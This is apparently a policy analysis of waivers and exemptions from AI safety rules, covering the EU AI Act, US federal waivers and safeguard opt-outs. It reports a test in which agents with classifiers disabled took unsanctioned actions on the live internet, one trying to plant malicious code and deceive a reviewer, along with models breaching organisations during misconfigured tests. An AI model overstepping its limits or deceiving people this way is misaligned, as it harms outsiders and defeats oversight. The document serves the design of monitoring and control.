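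In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that waivers were an ordinary NASA procedure and that managers had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule. In her account, engineers analysed each case seriously, worked out why the latest damage was tolerable, and then treated that amount of damage as normal. Slightly worse damage on a later flight therefore seemed only a small step. She called this the "normalization of deviance".

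If Vaughan is right, a signature and a written reason aren't enough, because NASA's procedures already required analysis and paperwork. Whoever renews a waiver should compare the current situation with the original requirement, not with the last waiver. It would also help to give the decision to someone new after one or two renewals.

### Systems that AI rules leave out

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 text, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and those developed solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. An agent with open internet access can harm outsiders even during a laboratory test, but it isn't obvious whether such a test would count as taking place in real-world conditions.

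Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system with a listed high-risk purpose, such as hiring, doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task like sorting applications by date. The provider makes this judgement and must document it, but doesn't need a regulator's approval first. The exclusion doesn't cover systems that profile people.

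The size thresholds in US state laws are simpler to check, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with $499 million in revenue avoids the most extensive duties, even if its model is as capable as a larger rival's. The EPA's threshold is better designed because it is based on how much harm the equipment could do without its safeguard.

The EU's Code of Practice lets developers skip some duties, such as evaluation by outsiders, for a model they judge at least as safe as a suitable reference model. This avoids repeating expensive work for a smaller version of a model already on sale. However, regulators should insist that the reference model had a full assessment. Otherwise, a developer could keep comparing each model with the one before, much as NASA's engineers compared each flight's damage with the previous flight's.

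### How US agencies use waivers

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) lets a US federal agency's chief AI officer waive any of the minimum practices for high-impact AI, including monitoring. The officer must first conclude in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

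The chief AI officer can't delegate this duty. They must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, certify every year that it is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must also publish a summary unless law or government policy prevents it.

These controls are good but have gaps. The memorandum doesn't limit how many times an officer can renew a waiver, and it doesn't require a compensating measure as a condition of granting one. The officer also works for the agency that wants the waiver. In January 2025, under the previous policy, the General Services Administration acknowledged in its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) that it had no distinct criteria for deciding on waivers.

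M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in and out. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could run one for years and still call it limited.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026. Even for systems they keep secret, they had to publish how many had waivers and how many requirements each waiver covered. But FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies didn't mention waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. It had excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory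 from independent review, even though it classified the tool as not high-impact and the requirement applies only to high-impact systems.

Agencies more often avoided the requirements by changing a system's label. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, which also exempted them.

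Agencies across the government listed 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes they are. That is about one for every four that stayed on the list. Some of these decisions were probably right, since a general office assistant rarely decides anything about people's rights. But an agency can easily argue that a use falls outside the test, because the test covers only AI that serves as a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision at all.

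Hiring shows why that phrase matters. In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably aren't high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). OPM's advice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, lets each agency make the final decision about whether a tool is high-impact. A tool that ranks 500 applicants could determine whose applications a manager reads, even if the manager makes every job offer.

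An agency can also miss the deadline, which in effect gives it a waiver with no written reason. An inspector examined five high-impact systems in use at the Internal Revenue Service and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The service agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

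The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with a revised directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's AI requirements, including bans on particular uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). One of those bans forbids officers from arresting someone solely because of an AI system's output. The chief AI officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons for a waiver. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the change has alarmed experts. Their concern is reasonable, because a department normally bans a use after deciding that no safeguard would make it acceptable.

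### Customers with fewer checks

OpenAI and Anthropic have let some approved business customers opt out of having their data stored. A hospital or law firm may need this to protect confidential records. The developer can still run classifiers while the model is working, but it can't review the conversations afterward. If a new type of attack became known in June, the developer couldn't search these customers' conversations from May for it.

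An operator could compensate by keeping the classifier's verdicts without the text and pausing any account that triggers several alarms. The customer could also store the logs and agree to search them if the developer reported a problem. Storing the logs this way would work if an honest customer's staff misused the agent, but not if the customer was the attacker.

Vetted security researchers may get weaker safeguards because a misuse classifier that blocks attackers also blocks people looking for flaws to fix. The developer knows who these researchers are and can keep recording what they do. But vetting doesn't protect against a stolen account or an agent that goes beyond what an honest user asked for, so action monitors should stay on when the misuse classifier is off.

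### Switching off safeguards for a test

Evaluators have an unusually good reason to ask for an exemption, since they can't measure how well a model hacks while a classifier blocks its attempts. But without the classifier, they have to control a more dangerous system.

*Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

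Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused material that earlier ones had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds.

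| Compensating measure | In place? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox separating agents from AISI's other systems | Yes | No agent tried to break out |
| General security monitoring | Yes | It detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began |
| A way to stop every run | Yes | Staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert |
| Detailed limits on internet access | No | Agents could contact real people and organisations |
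| A monitor watching the runs live | No | Nothing flagged or blocked the actions as they happened |
| An instruction not to deceive people or misuse internet access | No | AISI hadn't thought models with alignment training needed one |

The measures protected AISI better than they protected anyone else. The person who refused the malicious code wasn't one of AISI's safeguards and had never agreed to take part in the test.

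AISI acknowledges that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. So an exemption that was reasonable for a weak model stayed in place for a much stronger one. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding live monitoring, along with checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

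The models' intentions remain unclear. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Compensating measures must therefore work whether or not a model thinks the test is real.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. AISI had opened its test to the internet on purpose, but a misconfigured test can remove a protection that staff believe is still there. Evaluators should therefore test the containment before they switch off a classifier, for instance by checking that a harmless program inside the sandbox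 can't reach an outside address.

As in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the alert that finally stopped AISI's agents came from general security monitoring, not from a monitor built to watch the test. A rule on evaluations could let evaluators switch off a misuse classifier only if a separate monitor checks every action against the test's limits and can block any that exceed them.

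### What a good exemption needs

The better exemptions in these fields have several conditions in common, although few have all of them:

- Someone who doesn't benefit from the exemption grants it or can overturn it.
- The operator gives a written reason that is specific to the system.
- A compensating measure is working before the required check stops.
- The exemption ends on a set date, or earlier if the system changes.
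- Each renewal needs new evidence.
- The regulator can see how many exemptions are in force and how long they have lasted.

The last condition matters because short exemptions add up. In the hypothetical service with 10 million tasks a day, the monitor catches 80 harmful tasks a day, so about 20 would get through during a six-hour outage. A compensating measure that caught half as many as the monitor would reduce that to ten. But ten such outages in a year would still let through 100, even if each one met its deadline. A regulator could limit the total hours of outage as well as the length of each one, much as nuclear plants limit the combined risk of all their changes to test intervals.

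Exemptions can also be too hard to obtain. Shutting down the same service for six hours would stop 2.5 million tasks, nearly all of them harmless and some of which might be urgent, such as repairing a hospital's software. A strict rule could encourage operators to hide a broken monitor or relabel a system so that the rule doesn't apply. US agencies have recorded very few waivers but many decisions that a system isn't high-impact, so a low waiver count doesn't prove that everyone is complying.

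The paperwork is also a burden. The industry group behind the nuclear test-interval programme wrote separate guidance for one-time changes, and the NRC document describing it notes how many resources a full evaluation takes. A complete ban on switching off classifiers would have made AISI's July test safer, but developers and governments would have learned less about what the models could do.

Regulators can make short exemptions easy to get and longer ones progressively harder. If a monitor on a coding agent broke, an on-call engineer might approve the first four hours without it once the compensating measure was running. A senior manager outside the product team could approve up to three days, and only the regulator could approve anything longer.
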